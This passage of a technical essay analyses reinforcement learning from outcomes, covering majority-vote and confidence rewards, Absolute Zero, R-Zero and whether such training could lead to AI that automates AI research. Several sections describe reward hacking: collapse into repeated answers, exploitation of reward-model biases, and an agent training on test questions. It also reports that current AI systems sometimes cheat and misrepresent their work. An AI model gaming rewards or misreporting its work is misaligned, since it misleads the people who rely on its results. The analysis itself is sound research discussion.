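Nearly all of this evidence comes from models far smaller than R1-Zero. The largest model that Yue and colleagues tested had 32 billion parameters, and the detailed studies of training's effects used models with 1.5 to 8 billion. Size matters because DeepSeek's method worked only at 32 billion parameters and above. Larger models might combine skills in ways that small ones don't. They also know more to begin with, so elicitation might explain more of their gains.

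The training runs were also short. Zhang, Lu and colleagues used the model from step 460, and one of the programming models that Yue and colleagues compared had trained for 832 steps, while R1-Zero trained for 10,400. Du and colleagues found that format improves before reasoning does, so short runs probably make outcome training look more like elicitation than it is.

The test is practical for R1-Zero itself. DeepSeek has published both the base model and the trained one, and giving the base model 1,024 attempts at each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 would take 30,720 responses, about 0.6% of the number that R1-Zero generated during training. If the base model failed all 1,024 attempts at a problem that R1-Zero solves reliably, the base model's chance of solving that problem on a single attempt would very probably be below 0.3%.

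Outsiders can't run this test on the strongest current systems because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the base models behind them. Even with those base models, the result would be hard to interpret, because modern training mixes reinforcement learning with worked examples and copying from other models, and copying can add ability by itself. DeepSeek trains V4.1-Flash with this mix. A fair test would need a version of the model saved just before reinforcement learning, which only the company has.

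### Why a better first attempt matters

Yue and colleagues say they use pass@k to investigate the limits of a model's ability, not to judge its usefulness. Most users see one answer, so a base model that finds the solution once in 256 attempts is of little use to them unless something can pick out the right attempt. Choosing the most common answer doesn't help if the correct one appears only 2% of the time.

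When a verifier is available, extra attempts can replace training, but they cost money. In the experiment by Zhang, Lu and colleagues, the base model needed four attempts to score 20.8%, slightly above the 19.8% that the trained model scored with one. The difference in attempts can be much larger for hard problems. A model that solves a problem on 2% of its attempts needs 50 attempts on average, and the verifier has to check each of them.

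Reliability matters most when a task has many steps. Suppose a job consists of five problems in a row, each like the easier ones in the invented example, and nobody can check the work until the end. The base model, which solves each problem 40% of the time, completes the job on about 1% of its attempts. The trained model, at 95%, completes it about 77% of the time. Training can therefore make it possible to finish work that the base model almost never could, even if it adds no new knowledge.

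A base model's pass@256 is also a rough guide to what better training could still make reliable. With every algorithm Yue and colleagues tried, the trained models' pass@1 was more than 40 points below their base model's pass@256. Even if outcome training never taught these models anything new, it would still have much room to make them more reliable on problems they can already sometimes solve.

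## Training without human answers or human questions

R1-Zero learned without worked solutions, but people still supplied its questions and reference answers. If outcome training mostly makes a model reliable at what it can already do, the reference answers may be unnecessary too. Suppose a model solves a problem on a third of its attempts and makes a different mistake on each of the others. Its most common answer is then correct, and training can reward it without a reference answer. Removing human questions is harder, because the model has to write questions worth practising on.

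### Majority-vote rewards

*TTRL*, short for test-time reinforcement learning (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, April 2025), trained models on a test's questions without using the answers. The model writes 64 attempts at each question, and software treats the most common final answer as correct. The software then takes 32 of the attempts, gives each a reward of 1 if it matches that answer and 0 if it doesn't, and updates the model with GRPO. Apart from this majority-vote reward, the method is much like R1-Zero's.

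The best-known result is for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose score on AIME 2024 rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. Its average over four tests rose from 31.1% to 54.9%. Llama-3.1-8B gained less, from 26.8% to 35.0%.

A model that learns only from its own votes can become more accurate than its starting vote. In a run on AMC, a set of American school contest problems, single attempts by the trained model beat the starting model's vote by more than 20 points. TTRL takes a new vote at every step, so the labels can improve along with the model. On MATH-500, TTRL did nearly as well as training on the test's true answers.

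Some of these gains probably have little to do with mathematics. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, while TTRL raised it by 36.7. Zuo and colleagues also split MATH-500 by difficulty for a smaller version of the model. Before training, it solved 25.9% of the easiest problems and 22.3% of the hardest. Because these rates are so close, the model was probably failing for some reason other than the difficulty of the mathematics. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, close to the limit of 3,072, and training cut them to 624. Some of the improvement may have come from the model learning to stop and state an answer.

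### When the most common answer is wrong

Suppose 7 of 16 attempts at a question give the same wrong answer, 5 give the right answer, and the other 4 each give a different wrong answer. The table shows the GRPO advantages when the attempts are scored against the true answer and when they are scored against the answer chosen by majority vote.

| Attempts | Advantage with the true answer | Advantage with the majority vote |
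|---|---|---|
| 7 with the same wrong answer | −0.67 | +1.13 |
| 5 with the right answer | +1.48 | −0.88 |
| 4 with other wrong answers | −0.67 | −0.88 |

The vote reverses the sign of the advantage for the two largest groups of answers, so the update makes the popular mistake more likely and the right answer less likely. The mistake will then probably win the next vote by a wider margin. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle. If it continues until all 16 attempts give the wrong answer, the model's reward will have risen from 44% to 100% while its accuracy fell from 31% to zero. Every advantage is then zero, so further training on this question can't correct the error.

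Zuo and colleagues explain why training can work even when many labels are wrong. On AIME 2024, the vote initially picked the right answer for only 37% of questions, yet 92% of individual rewards were correct. The model's mistakes were so varied that the most common answer made up only 16.6% of its attempts. Most wrong attempts therefore differed from the wrong label and correctly received a zero, which Zuo and colleagues call a "lucky hit".

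The 92% figure overstates the quality of the training signal. Suppose 3 of 16 attempts share a wrong answer, 1 is right and the other 12 give scattered wrong answers. Those 12 correctly get zero reward, so 75% of rewards are correct. But training reinforces only the 3 attempts that share a wrong answer, each with an advantage of +2.08, while the correct attempt gets −0.48, the same as the scattered ones. Training can still help overall if the questions with correct labels teach the model something that carries over to other questions.

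More samples would correct a vote that went wrong by chance, but not one in which the model's most probable answer is wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly concludes that one source of label error can't generally be identified or corrected without outside supervision.

### Early gains and later collapse

A month after TTRL, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues used nearly the same reward in longer runs in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three collections of problems and tested it on other problems. The model made 32 attempts at each question, and all of them counted in both the vote and the update. For comparison, they also ran ordinary training with true answers.

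On MATH and older AIME problems, the majority-vote reward matched the peak scores from true answers. On DAPO, a collection of 17,398 contest problems, scores in the two runs rose together at first. The majority-vote run then peaked at around 400 to 600 steps and declined, while the run with true answers kept improving. At its peak, the majority-vote run reached about 75% of the other run's final performance. Training on MATH also collapsed when it continued beyond two passes through the data.

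After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This behaviour maximises the reward, which is based on agreement among the model's own answers, and it may be easier to learn than mathematics.

When the failure occurred, the model's reward jumped, its output moved sharply away from the base model's, and its accuracy on the separate tests fell, all at about the same time. Only measuring accuracy requires correct answers. Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training early, using a small set of questions with known answers to find when accuracy peaks. This works, but it brings human answers back into the method as a safeguard.

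In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested whether better settings could prevent the decline. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO and varied the sampling temperature, batch size, penalty for drifting and number of attempts. Nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

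Small training sets were an exception. He and colleagues suggest that training on a few questions changes the model only locally, which may explain why TTRL worked on AIME's 30 questions while longer runs on thousands of questions failed. They recommend the method for adapting a model to a small, specific set of problems. They also use the number of steps before collapse to quickly estimate how much a base model would gain from ordinary reinforcement learning.

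### Confidence rewards

A model can also earn a reward for being confident, with no vote at all. The reward is higher when the model puts most of the probability for each next token on a few candidates. One version is the negative of the average entropy:

r = −(1/T) · Σₜ Hₜ

Here T is the number of tokens in the response and Hₜ is the entropy at token t, which is low when the model strongly favours one continuation. A second version multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in the response. A third, called self-certainty, measures how far each prediction is from giving every token an equal chance. All three are based on the assumption that the model's answers are more often right when its predictions are more confident.

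He and colleagues compared four confidence rewards with majority voting. All five helped at first and did harm later, but in different ways. Multiplying token probabilities favours short answers, so the model learned to answer too briefly. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer scores 0.35 and a 100-token answer scores 0.00003. Rewards that average over the tokens led to repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict and lowers the average entropy. Performance declined most slowly with self-certainty and majority voting.

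He and colleagues then trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence. In 22 cases, training raised the probability of the model's initial top answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. In the other three, the top answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

Training can still help with questions outside the training set. After training on six problems for which its most confident attempts were mostly wrong, the model went from wrong to right on two others. But these same two had improved when the model trained on them directly, so they were already close to being solved. The experiment doesn't establish how often gains carry over between questions.

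### Why the starting majority tends to win

He and colleagues also prove a result about the majority-vote reward. Let p be the share of a model's probability that leads to the majority answer on one question. If training reached the best possible result for the current reward before the next vote, the new share p′ would satisfy

p′ / (1 − p′) = e^(1/β) · p / (1 − p)

where β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the current model. Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by the same number. With β set to 1 for illustration, the number is 2.72. The wrong answer in the earlier example would then go from 44% to 68%, 85% and 94% in three rounds, while the right answer would fall from 31% to 18%, 8% and 3%. Real runs use a much smaller β, which makes the ideal jump far larger, but each update completes only a small part of it.

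The theorem states that the majority answer's share approaches 100%. It assumes that the same answer wins every vote, that its share rises at every step, and that the reward comes only from the vote. A share can keep rising and still level off below 100%, so the theorem's rapid convergence depends on the idealized update.

The first assumption doesn't hold for every question. In the TTRL run on AMC, the accuracy of the majority vote rose during training, which could hardly have happened if the winning answers had never changed. What the model learns from one question can change the winning answer on another, but the theorem treats each question separately. The theorem explains how errors become entrenched, but doesn't prove that a closed loop can never correct one.

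### Absolute Zero: questions that a computer can check

TTRL and the runs by Shafayat and colleagues used questions from human collections. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removed the human questions too. One model proposes problems and solves them, and a Python interpreter supplies the answers by running programs.

Training starts with one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. At each step, the proposer sees a few earlier examples and writes a different program and an input for it. The system runs the program in Python to get the output, and rejects programs that fail, use certain risky packages or give different results when run twice. Each valid combination of program, input and output can become one of three kinds of question.

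| Kind of question | What the solver sees | What it must produce | How Python checks the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Program and input | The output | Compares it with the real output |
| Abduction | Program and output | An input that gives this output | Runs the program on the proposed input |
| Induction | Some input–output pairs and a short description | The program | Runs it on pairs that the solver has not seen |

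For induction, the proposer takes an existing program and writes new inputs and a description for it. The solver gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward is zero if the solver's attempts all fail or all succeed, and otherwise 1 − s, where s is the share that succeed. Both roles lose points for badly formatted text, and both sets of rewards update the same model.

This reward favours questions harder than those the solver gets right half the time. If the solver makes n attempts and has a true chance p of success on each, the proposer's expected reward is

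(1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 8 attempts, the expected reward is highest at a success rate of about 26%. Harder questions would earn more if solved, but all 8 attempts are too likely to fail.

Zhao and colleagues report the average of a model's programming and mathematics scores. Their training raised this average from 40.2% to 50.4% for Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a version of Qwen2.5-7B with extra training on code. The model's mathematics score rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, although their training used only programs. Larger models gained more, with increases of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.2 points.

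Absolute Zero's 50.4% was 1.8 points above the best earlier model in the comparison, Open-Reasoner-Zero, which trained on 57,000 human-collected questions, but the two started from different models. In a fairer comparison, where both started from the plain Qwen2.5-7B base, Absolute Zero reached 46.8% and Open-Reasoner-Zero 48.6%, so training on self-written questions worked almost as well as training on human-collected ones.

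Training the proposer also mattered less than one would expect from the design. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, the average score fell by just 1.4 points. Removing the earlier examples from the proposer's prompt lowered the average by 3.0 points and the mathematics score by about 5, perhaps because the questions became less varied.

Checking answers with Python keeps this loop from rewarding wrong answers just because they are common, as a majority vote would, but it doesn't show whether a question is worth learning from. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) analyses a similar game and finds that a sufficiently capable proposer can win with several strategies that teach the solver nothing useful.

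This could happen in Absolute Zero. In an invented example, a program scrambles its input through a long calculation and returns a number from 0 to 3, and the question asks for an input that gives 2. About a quarter of blind guesses would succeed. Python would accept the question, the proposer would earn almost the highest possible average reward, and the solver would learn only to guess.

The training curves would not clearly show this, because even in a healthy loop the solver's success rate on new questions may stay flat as the questions get harder. The sign of trouble is a proposer that keeps earning rewards while scores on outside tests stop rising. Zhao and colleagues don't report such a breakdown. After 200 steps, their 7- and 14-billion-parameter models were still improving on tests similar to the training tasks, while the 3-billion-parameter model seemed to level off.

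### R-Zero: questions without a checker

*R-Zero*, by Huang, Yu and colleagues, removed the code interpreter as well. It was released in August 2025 and later published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. R-Zero begins with two copies of one base model, which take turns training. The proposer, called the Challenger, writes mathematics questions, and the other copy, the Solver, answers them.

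First, the Solver stays fixed while the Challenger trains with GRPO. The Solver answers each new question 10 times. If p̂ is the share of answers that match the most common one, the Challenger's reward for the question is

1 − 2 · |p̂ − ½|

minus a penalty for writing questions too similar to others in the same batch. The total can't go below zero. The reward is highest when half of the answers agree.

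Next, the Challenger stays fixed and writes 8,000 candidate questions. The Solver again answers each one 10 times, and software keeps only the questions on which 3 to 7 answers match the most common one. The Solver then trains on these questions with GRPO, using the most common answer as the label. The cycle runs three times.

The table gives each model's average score on seven mathematics tests. The second column gives the scores after the Solver trained on questions from an untrained Challenger.

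| Base model | Before training | Untrained Challenger | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.6% | 44.4% | 48.1% | 48.4% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.2% | 51.9% | 53.4% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.6% | 27.5% | 27.8% | 28.2% | 29.3% |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.4% | 37.0% | 37.8% | 38.2% | 38.5% |

Every model improved in every round, but the Qwen models made most of their gains in the first. Qwen3-4B-Base gained 5.5 points in round 1 and 1.0 over the next two rounds combined. Its largest gain was on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 72.6% to 92.1%. Training on questions from an untrained Challenger was enough to raise that score to 87.9%. On AIME 2025, its score fell from 6.2% to 4.3%, a small difference on a test of 30 problems.

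Some of the improvement carried over to other subjects. Huang and colleagues report that after three rounds, scores on general reasoning tests had risen by 3.8 points for Qwen3-8B-Base and 3.7 for OctoThinker-3B.

The labels became less accurate as the questions got harder. VentureBeat reported that 79% of the majority answers were correct in the first round and 63% by the third, judged against a stronger language model. Chengsong Huang, the paper's first author, acknowledged to VentureBeat that this was a fundamental problem for self-evolving models and called the work a proof of concept. The Solvers' scores were still rising in round 3, so label accuracy fell before performance did.

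The design makes this decline likely. The Challenger's reward depends on how often the Solver's answers to a question match, and a split vote can mean that the question is difficult, ambiguous or impossible to answer. In the earlier example, 7 of 16 attempts agreed on a wrong answer. A question with that split would earn the Challenger 0.875 out of 1 before any repetition penalty, and the filter would keep it, so the Solver would train on the wrong answer.

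The filter also removes the questions on which "lucky hits" are most common. It keeps a question only if at least 30% of the answers match the label, so if the label is wrong, at least 30% of the answers earn a reward they should not get. However, it does exclude questions on which nearly all the answers differ, which Huang and colleagues expect to be the worst ones.

Huang and colleagues justify the 50% target with a theorem that the possible improvement from a question is at least proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. This lower bound is highest at 50%. The theorem takes the reward as given, so if the label is wrong, a high p(1 − p) means that the Solver has a lot of room to move towards the wrong answer.

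### Attempts to stabilize the loops

In *Stabilizing Unsupervised Self-Evolution of MLLMs via Continuous Softened Retracing reSampling*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) replace the all-or-nothing vote with a reward proportional to how often each answer appears. They calculate how quickly the popular answer pulls ahead of a rarer one. In the example with 7 wrong and 5 right attempts, and with β again set to 1, an ordinary vote multiplies the ratio of wrong to right answers by 2.72 in each round. A frequency reward multiplies it by 1.13 at first, so the error still grows, but much more slowly.

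The full method therefore also restarts the model partway through its solutions. An answer's reward rises if the answer becomes more common among these fresh continuations and falls if it becomes rarer. With the best setting, the adjustment is at most 20% either way, so a rarer answer can overtake a popular one only if the two were already close. The average score of a 7-billion-parameter model on four tests of mathematics with images rose from 50.9% to 53.4%, compared with 51.6% for the best majority-vote method tested.

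*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly objects that a vote discards information the other answers could provide. It proves that the vote's rewards can't carry more information about correctness than the attempts themselves. This limit is weak because it doesn't establish how much information is lost or how to find the correct answer.

Other researchers have changed how the loop chooses questions. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a reward for questions on which several versions of the Solver disagree. This could reveal a mistake that one version makes confidently, but not one that they all share. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) uses a fixed base model to write questions on predefined topics instead of training a Challenger. The method then alters these questions and selects those on which the Solver is least certain. This removes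 the instability caused by training a Challenger, but not the instability caused by using the Solver's own answers as labels.

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) builds on R-Zero but adds a little human guidance. It also alternates between the two roles more often, training the Challenger for 5 steps and then the Solver for 10. The Solver's accuracy on its own training questions drops sharply whenever a new batch arrives. *SCOPE* (2026) extends the method to open-ended tasks that software grades against a list of criteria. Its training reward also fell when harder tasks arrived, but it then recovered and trended upward over three rounds for all three models. Reward can therefore fall suddenly during normal training, although a sudden rise can be a sign of collapse.

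The surest remedy is to check answers against something the model doesn't control. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* uses tools to check the attempts, which can overturn a popular but wrong answer. He and colleagues favour tasks that are hard to solve but easy to check. For instance, finding the antiderivative of a function can be difficult, but a program can test a proposed one by evaluating it at a few points. They also point to methods that hide the next part of an ordinary text and reward the model for predicting it. Both kinds of reward come from outside the model, though text prediction depends on a large supply of human writing. In their own experiment with easily checked tasks, the model kept improving without the usual collapse, which they describe as preliminary evidence.

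In a small experiment, *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) tested whether a system could discover the hidden rule behind some data by repeatedly training on its own output. Its accuracy on outside data stayed at 53.8%, about where it began. When an independent verifier checked the results, accuracy rose to 99.0%, and to 100% when the system also chose which cases to check. The large difference is unsurprising, because the verifier gave the system new information about the rule. The experiment is mainly useful for showing that a closed loop can stay consistent with its own evidence while learning nothing about the world.

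Longer loops seem more likely to level off than to keep accelerating. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which self-evolution reliably improved on the base model but, given enough computing power, plateaued below the results of training with true labels. The survey also covers an argument that genuine self-evolution needs each round of self-written data to contain more that the model can learn. Many proposer–solver experiments are too short to test this. For example, R-Zero and SCOPE each report three rounds.

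### What the formal results assume

None of these proofs covers every form of self-evolution. Their conclusions depend on where the reward comes from, and several assume there is no outside checker.

| Result | What it assumes | Outside checker | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | The same answer wins every vote, and its share always rises | None | The model settles on its first majority answer |
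| Yu and colleagues | Each round reaches the ideal update | None | Frequency rewards slow the drift towards popular answers |
| *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* | The reward comes from a majority vote | None | The vote adds no information about correctness |
| Huang and colleagues | The reward is valid | Takes the reward as given | A 50% success rate maximizes a lower bound on what the Solver can learn |
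| A proof covered in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* | A solver learns from a verifier | The verifier's accuracy is part of the model | The verifier's accuracy limits the improvement |

*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) classifies improvement more generally. In the first kind, a system finds solutions more often but cannot solve anything new. In the second, it learns to do unaided what it previously could do only with optional support, such as extra search. In the third, which the paper calls frontier expansion, it can solve a task that the earlier system could not solve even with that support. These categories resemble the distinction between eliciting an ability and adding one, but they apply to a whole system and its tools.

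The paper proves that expansion is possible in one constructed case, so it doesn't support the view that self-improvement is impossible in principle. It also shows that a better score does not prove expansion, and that repeating an unreliable check can make it reliable only if the check has a justified connection to correctness. These results apply to precisely defined families of systems and don't limit how fast practical systems can improve.

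### The human inputs that remain

"Zero data" in the titles of Absolute Zero and R-Zero means that the models were given no human-written questions or answers during reinforcement learning. The models had already learned from huge amounts of human text, and people designed the training loops. The table compares what each method still needed.

| Method | Base model | Questions | Verifier | Prompts and filters | Stopping rule |
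|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuo and colleagues (TTRL) | Existing Qwen, Llama and other models | Human-written test questions | Majority vote, using software that extracts the answers | 64 attempts vote and 32 train the model | 10, 30 or 80 passes, depending on the test |
| Shafayat and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Human-written collections | Majority vote, using software that extracts the answers | Drops questions without a readable answer | Small set with true answers recommended |
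| Zhao and colleagues (Absolute Zero) | Existing Qwen and Llama models | Written by the model, starting from one example program | Python | Separate prompts for each role and kind of task; bans risky packages and programs with varying results | Number of steps set by the researchers |
| Huang and colleagues (R-Zero) | Existing Qwen and OctoThinker models | Written by the Challenger, in mathematics only | Majority vote | Question-writing prompt, repetition penalty, and a filter for 3 to 7 matching answers out of 10 | Three rounds |

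## Whether learning from outcomes leads to AI that develops AI

In every self-training method described so far, people chose the base model, designed the verifier and decided when to stop. Choices like these are a large part of AI research. A system that made them well would be developing AI, so a model that learns from outcomes can seem close to one that builds its own successors. In a January 2026 workshop report, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes two reactions to AI companies' growing use of AI in their own research. Some observers see this as evidence that full automation is coming, while others see a mundane extension of existing software tools.

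Getting from R1-Zero to AI that develops AI, and then to runaway progress, takes five premises:

1. Outcome rewards can replace human demonstrations.
2. The training loop can keep improving a model without new human input.
3. Checking the results of AI research is cheap enough to use them as rewards.
4. Skill learned on checkable work carries over to work that is hard to check, such as choosing what to study.
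5. Better models speed up the next round of research by more than the remaining problems slow it down.

AI could take over much of AI research even if people kept supplying demonstrations and questions, as long as its results were easy to check in some parts of the work and its skill extended to the parts without a check. The premise about speed matters only for the claim that progress would then accelerate.

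*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes a detailed case for taking that further claim seriously. The paper defines an "intelligence explosion" as an AI-driven acceleration that packs years of progress into months or less. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the reinforcement-learning pioneer Andrew Barto. They also include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose employers are trying to automate AI research. Their argument doesn't depend on R1-Zero's method. They discuss learning from checked attempts as a way around a shortage of human data, and say "the key question" is how widely that approach generalizes.

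### Experience in place of demonstrations

Three months after DeepSeek's preprint, Silver and Sutton (2025) argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI would soon learn mainly from its own experience. David Silver was the first author of the AlphaZero paper, and Richard Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. They argue that developers are using up the best human data, and that imitation can't supply theorems or scientific results that people haven't found yet. In their view, an agent needs data that improves as the agent does.

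Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes proofs in a formal language that software can check. It started from around 100,000 proofs written by people and generated 100 million more using the checker. It then performed at medal level on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Silver and Sutton also quote DeepSeek's remark that R1-Zero developed its strategies from "the right incentives".

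Both examples support the premise about demonstrations if the starting model is good enough. AlphaProof began with human proofs and R1-Zero with 14.8 trillion tokens of text, and DeepSeek's method failed on its smallest base models. Outcome rewards can evidently take over from human demonstrations in mathematics and programming, but neither system shows that they could replace demonstrations from the beginning.

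The premise that the loop can run without new human input is less secure. Silver and Sutton distinguish "human prejudgement", where an expert rates an action without seeing its consequences, from a "grounded" reward, which measures what the action led to. An expert who rates a cake recipe without tasting the cake is prejudging it, whereas a rating from someone who has eaten the cake is grounded. Prejudgement limits an agent to strategies that the rater can appreciate. Silver and Sutton write that without grounding, an agent becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

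Majority voting creates a narrower echo chamber, made of the model's own answers. Long training runs that used it on large question sets ended in collapse. In Absolute Zero, which uses an outside checker, the larger models were still improving after 200 training steps. This contrast fits Silver and Sutton's account, but 200 steps is a short run, and NVIDIA's much longer run needed constant supervision. Silver and Sutton's essay is a forecast, and it reports no experiment in which an agent improves indefinitely from a continuing stream of experience.

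### What a verifier can check in AI research

To learn a task from outcomes, a model needs a way to check its answers, and it must sometimes succeed at that task or at tasks similar enough for the skill to carry over. For example, one multiplication is enough to check two proposed prime factors of a 600-digit number, but a model that guessed at the factors would almost never earn a reward. It is therefore too strong, taken literally, when Guo and colleagues write in the Nature paper of "immense potential for solving any task that can be effectively evaluated by a verifier", however complex the task is for people.

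AI research looks favourable in both respects. Chan and colleagues expect companies to automate it before most other work because it is mainly digital and has many clear measures of success. An agent can change a training program, run it and see whether the change helped, while biologists often have to wait longer for noisier evidence. But some kinds of AI research are much easier to check than others. The examples and times in this table are illustrative.

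| Work | Possible check | Time to a result | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a program faster | Compare running time and output with the old version | Seconds to minutes | Failures on untested inputs |
| Fixing a bug | Run a set of tests | Minutes | Bugs the tests don't cover |
| Improving a training method | Train a small model and measure its errors | Hours to days | Whether the gain survives in a large model |
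| Designing a test of ability | See whether it predicts performance in real use | Weeks to months | Uses that nobody has tried |
| Choosing a research direction | See what the research eventually makes possible | Months to years | What another direction would have achieved |

The work in the table that is easiest to check is also the most similar to programming, where training on outcomes already works. For work further down the table, results take longer to arrive and are weaker evidence of whether the original decision was good.

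### The cost of an attempt

A reward teaches a model only as much as its result reveals. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, a pass-or-fail result carries on average

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. The maximum is 1 bit, when success and failure are equally likely. At a success rate of 10% the figure is 0.47 bits, at 1% it is 0.08, and at 0.1% it is 0.01. A failure that was almost certain tells the training algorithm almost nothing.

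A worked solution can carry far more information than an outcome alone. If a model gave each token of a 1,000-token solution a probability of 0.8 before training on it, each token carries −log₂ 0.8 ≈ 0.32 bits, for a total of about 322 bits. Many of those bits concern wording rather than reasoning, so the comparison exaggerates the advantage. The difference still helps explain why DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model learned so much more from R1's written solutions than from its own trial and error.

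Getting little information from each attempt is a minor problem when attempts take little compute. R1-Zero's training run used 512 chips and completed a step of 512 attempts in about 69 seconds, so each attempt took about 69 seconds of one chip's time, including the writing, the checking and the update. The rule-based checks were still slow enough that Guo and colleagues ran them alongside other work to hide the delay. The table compares that run with a hypothetical one in which every attempt is an 8-hour experiment on a single chip. The hypothetical figures cover only the experiments.

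| | R1-Zero | 8-hour experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Chip time per attempt | 69 seconds | 8 hours |
| Chip time per update of 512 attempts | 9.7 hours | 4,096 hours |
| Chip time for 10,400 updates | 101,000 hours | 42.6 million hours |
| Cost at $2 per chip-hour | $202,000 | $85 million |
| Duration, with the 512 attempts in parallel | 8 days | 9.5 years |

At a success rate of 1%, the 8-hour experiments yield one bit for every 99 hours of chip time. If each experiment needed eight chips, the cost would rise to about $680 million, but the duration would stay the same. More money can buy more parallel attempts, but each would still have to run to completion.

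Developers can reduce these figures in several ways. Many small models improved within a few hundred updates, and 500 updates of 8 hours each would take about five and a half months. Updating the model while long attempts are still running, as DeepSeek now does, also saves time. A numerical result also provides more information than a pass or fail. An experiment that can distinguish 16 equally likely levels of improvement provides 4 bits, minus whatever is lost to noise.

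An agent can also learn during an attempt, for example by reading an error message and correcting its next experiment. Silver and Sutton count this as learning from experience, even if the model's parameters don't change. Training on outcomes then makes the habit of correcting errors permanent only to the extent that it raises the final score.

Smaller experiments would save the most. Chan and colleagues report that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small training runs, but they may learn little from such runs about what works at the largest scale. The premise that checking results takes few resources therefore holds for much engineering. Whether it holds for the experiments that matter most to a leading AI company depends on how well results from small experiments predict those from large ones.

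### When the judge is another model

When no rule can score a model's work, developers can train a reward model to score it. This would let them train models on many more tasks, but Guo and colleagues call large-scale reinforcement learning on complex tasks without a reliable reward "an open challenge".

To make the training data for DeepSeek's helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair of responses four times, with the two responses in random order, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear difference in score. It also balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses so that the reward model would not learn to favour long ones. Even so, when DeepSeek trained a model with this reward model, the reward scores kept rising while the trained model's results on programming problems from the contest site Codeforces fell. Guo and colleagues attribute such failures to systematic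 biases in the reward model, which the trained model learns to exploit.

The way GRPO calculates advantages makes rare loopholes dangerous. Suppose that one response in 1,000 contains a kind of phrase that the judge greatly overrates. Most groups of 16 attempts will not include such a response, but when one does, it may score far above the other 15 if their scores are similar. GRPO then gives it an advantage of nearly +3.87, about what a lone correct answer would get. At the initial rate, a run of R1-Zero's length, with 5.3 million attempts, would produce about 5,300 of these responses. The actual number would be higher because training reinforces the phrase each time it is rewarded, which makes the model use it more often.

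A precise rule is harder to game, but it can still measure the wrong thing. An agent rewarded for lowering a model's errors on a test could train the model on the test questions, producing an accurate score but worthless research. Chan and colleagues note that current AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, so this is a practical concern.

Researchers are trying to make judges more reliable. SCOPE, for instance, gives the judge a list of criteria so that each decision is smaller. But this doesn't remove two biases that Pan and colleagues warn about: language models used as judges tend to favor their own output, and the order of the answers tends to affect their judgments.

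Silver and Sutton propose using a neural network to turn a person's goal into a reward based on real measurements. For someone who wants to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and step count, then adjust the combination when the person is dissatisfied. This ties the reward to events outside the model, but the network still determines which events count, so it could learn a poor substitute for the goal. Silver and Sutton expect that people could often correct such mistakes gradually, but they don't guarantee it. In AI research the corrections may come late, because improvement on a badly chosen measurement can look like progress until somebody tries the resulting model on other work.

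### Choosing what to study

Someone might reply that the choice of question doesn't need a separate check. Silver and Sutton cite the hypothesis that maximizing a single reward could produce broad intelligence, because even a simple goal in a complex environment calls for many skills. On this view, a company could tell an agent to improve a model, let it choose its own approach, and reward it for the final improvement. Choices that lead to better models would then become more common.

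The reasoning is sound in principle, but a project's single score reflects the question, the experimental design, the code and luck together. Suppose that projects on promising questions succeed 30% of the time and projects on poor ones 20%. Telling the two kinds apart with reasonable confidence takes about 150 projects of each. At a month per project, those 300 projects would take 25 years if run one after another, although many could run at once.

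Experiments on ordinary skills give mixed evidence on whether training in one skill improves others. Training on programs raised Absolute Zero's mathematics scores, and training on mathematics raised R-Zero's general reasoning scores. When DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning on checkable reasoning problems to an intermediate version of R1, its AIME score rose sharply, but the effect on its open-ended answers was inconsistent. Its score rose on AlpacaEval 2.0 but fell by 3.8 points on Arena-Hard, a similar test.

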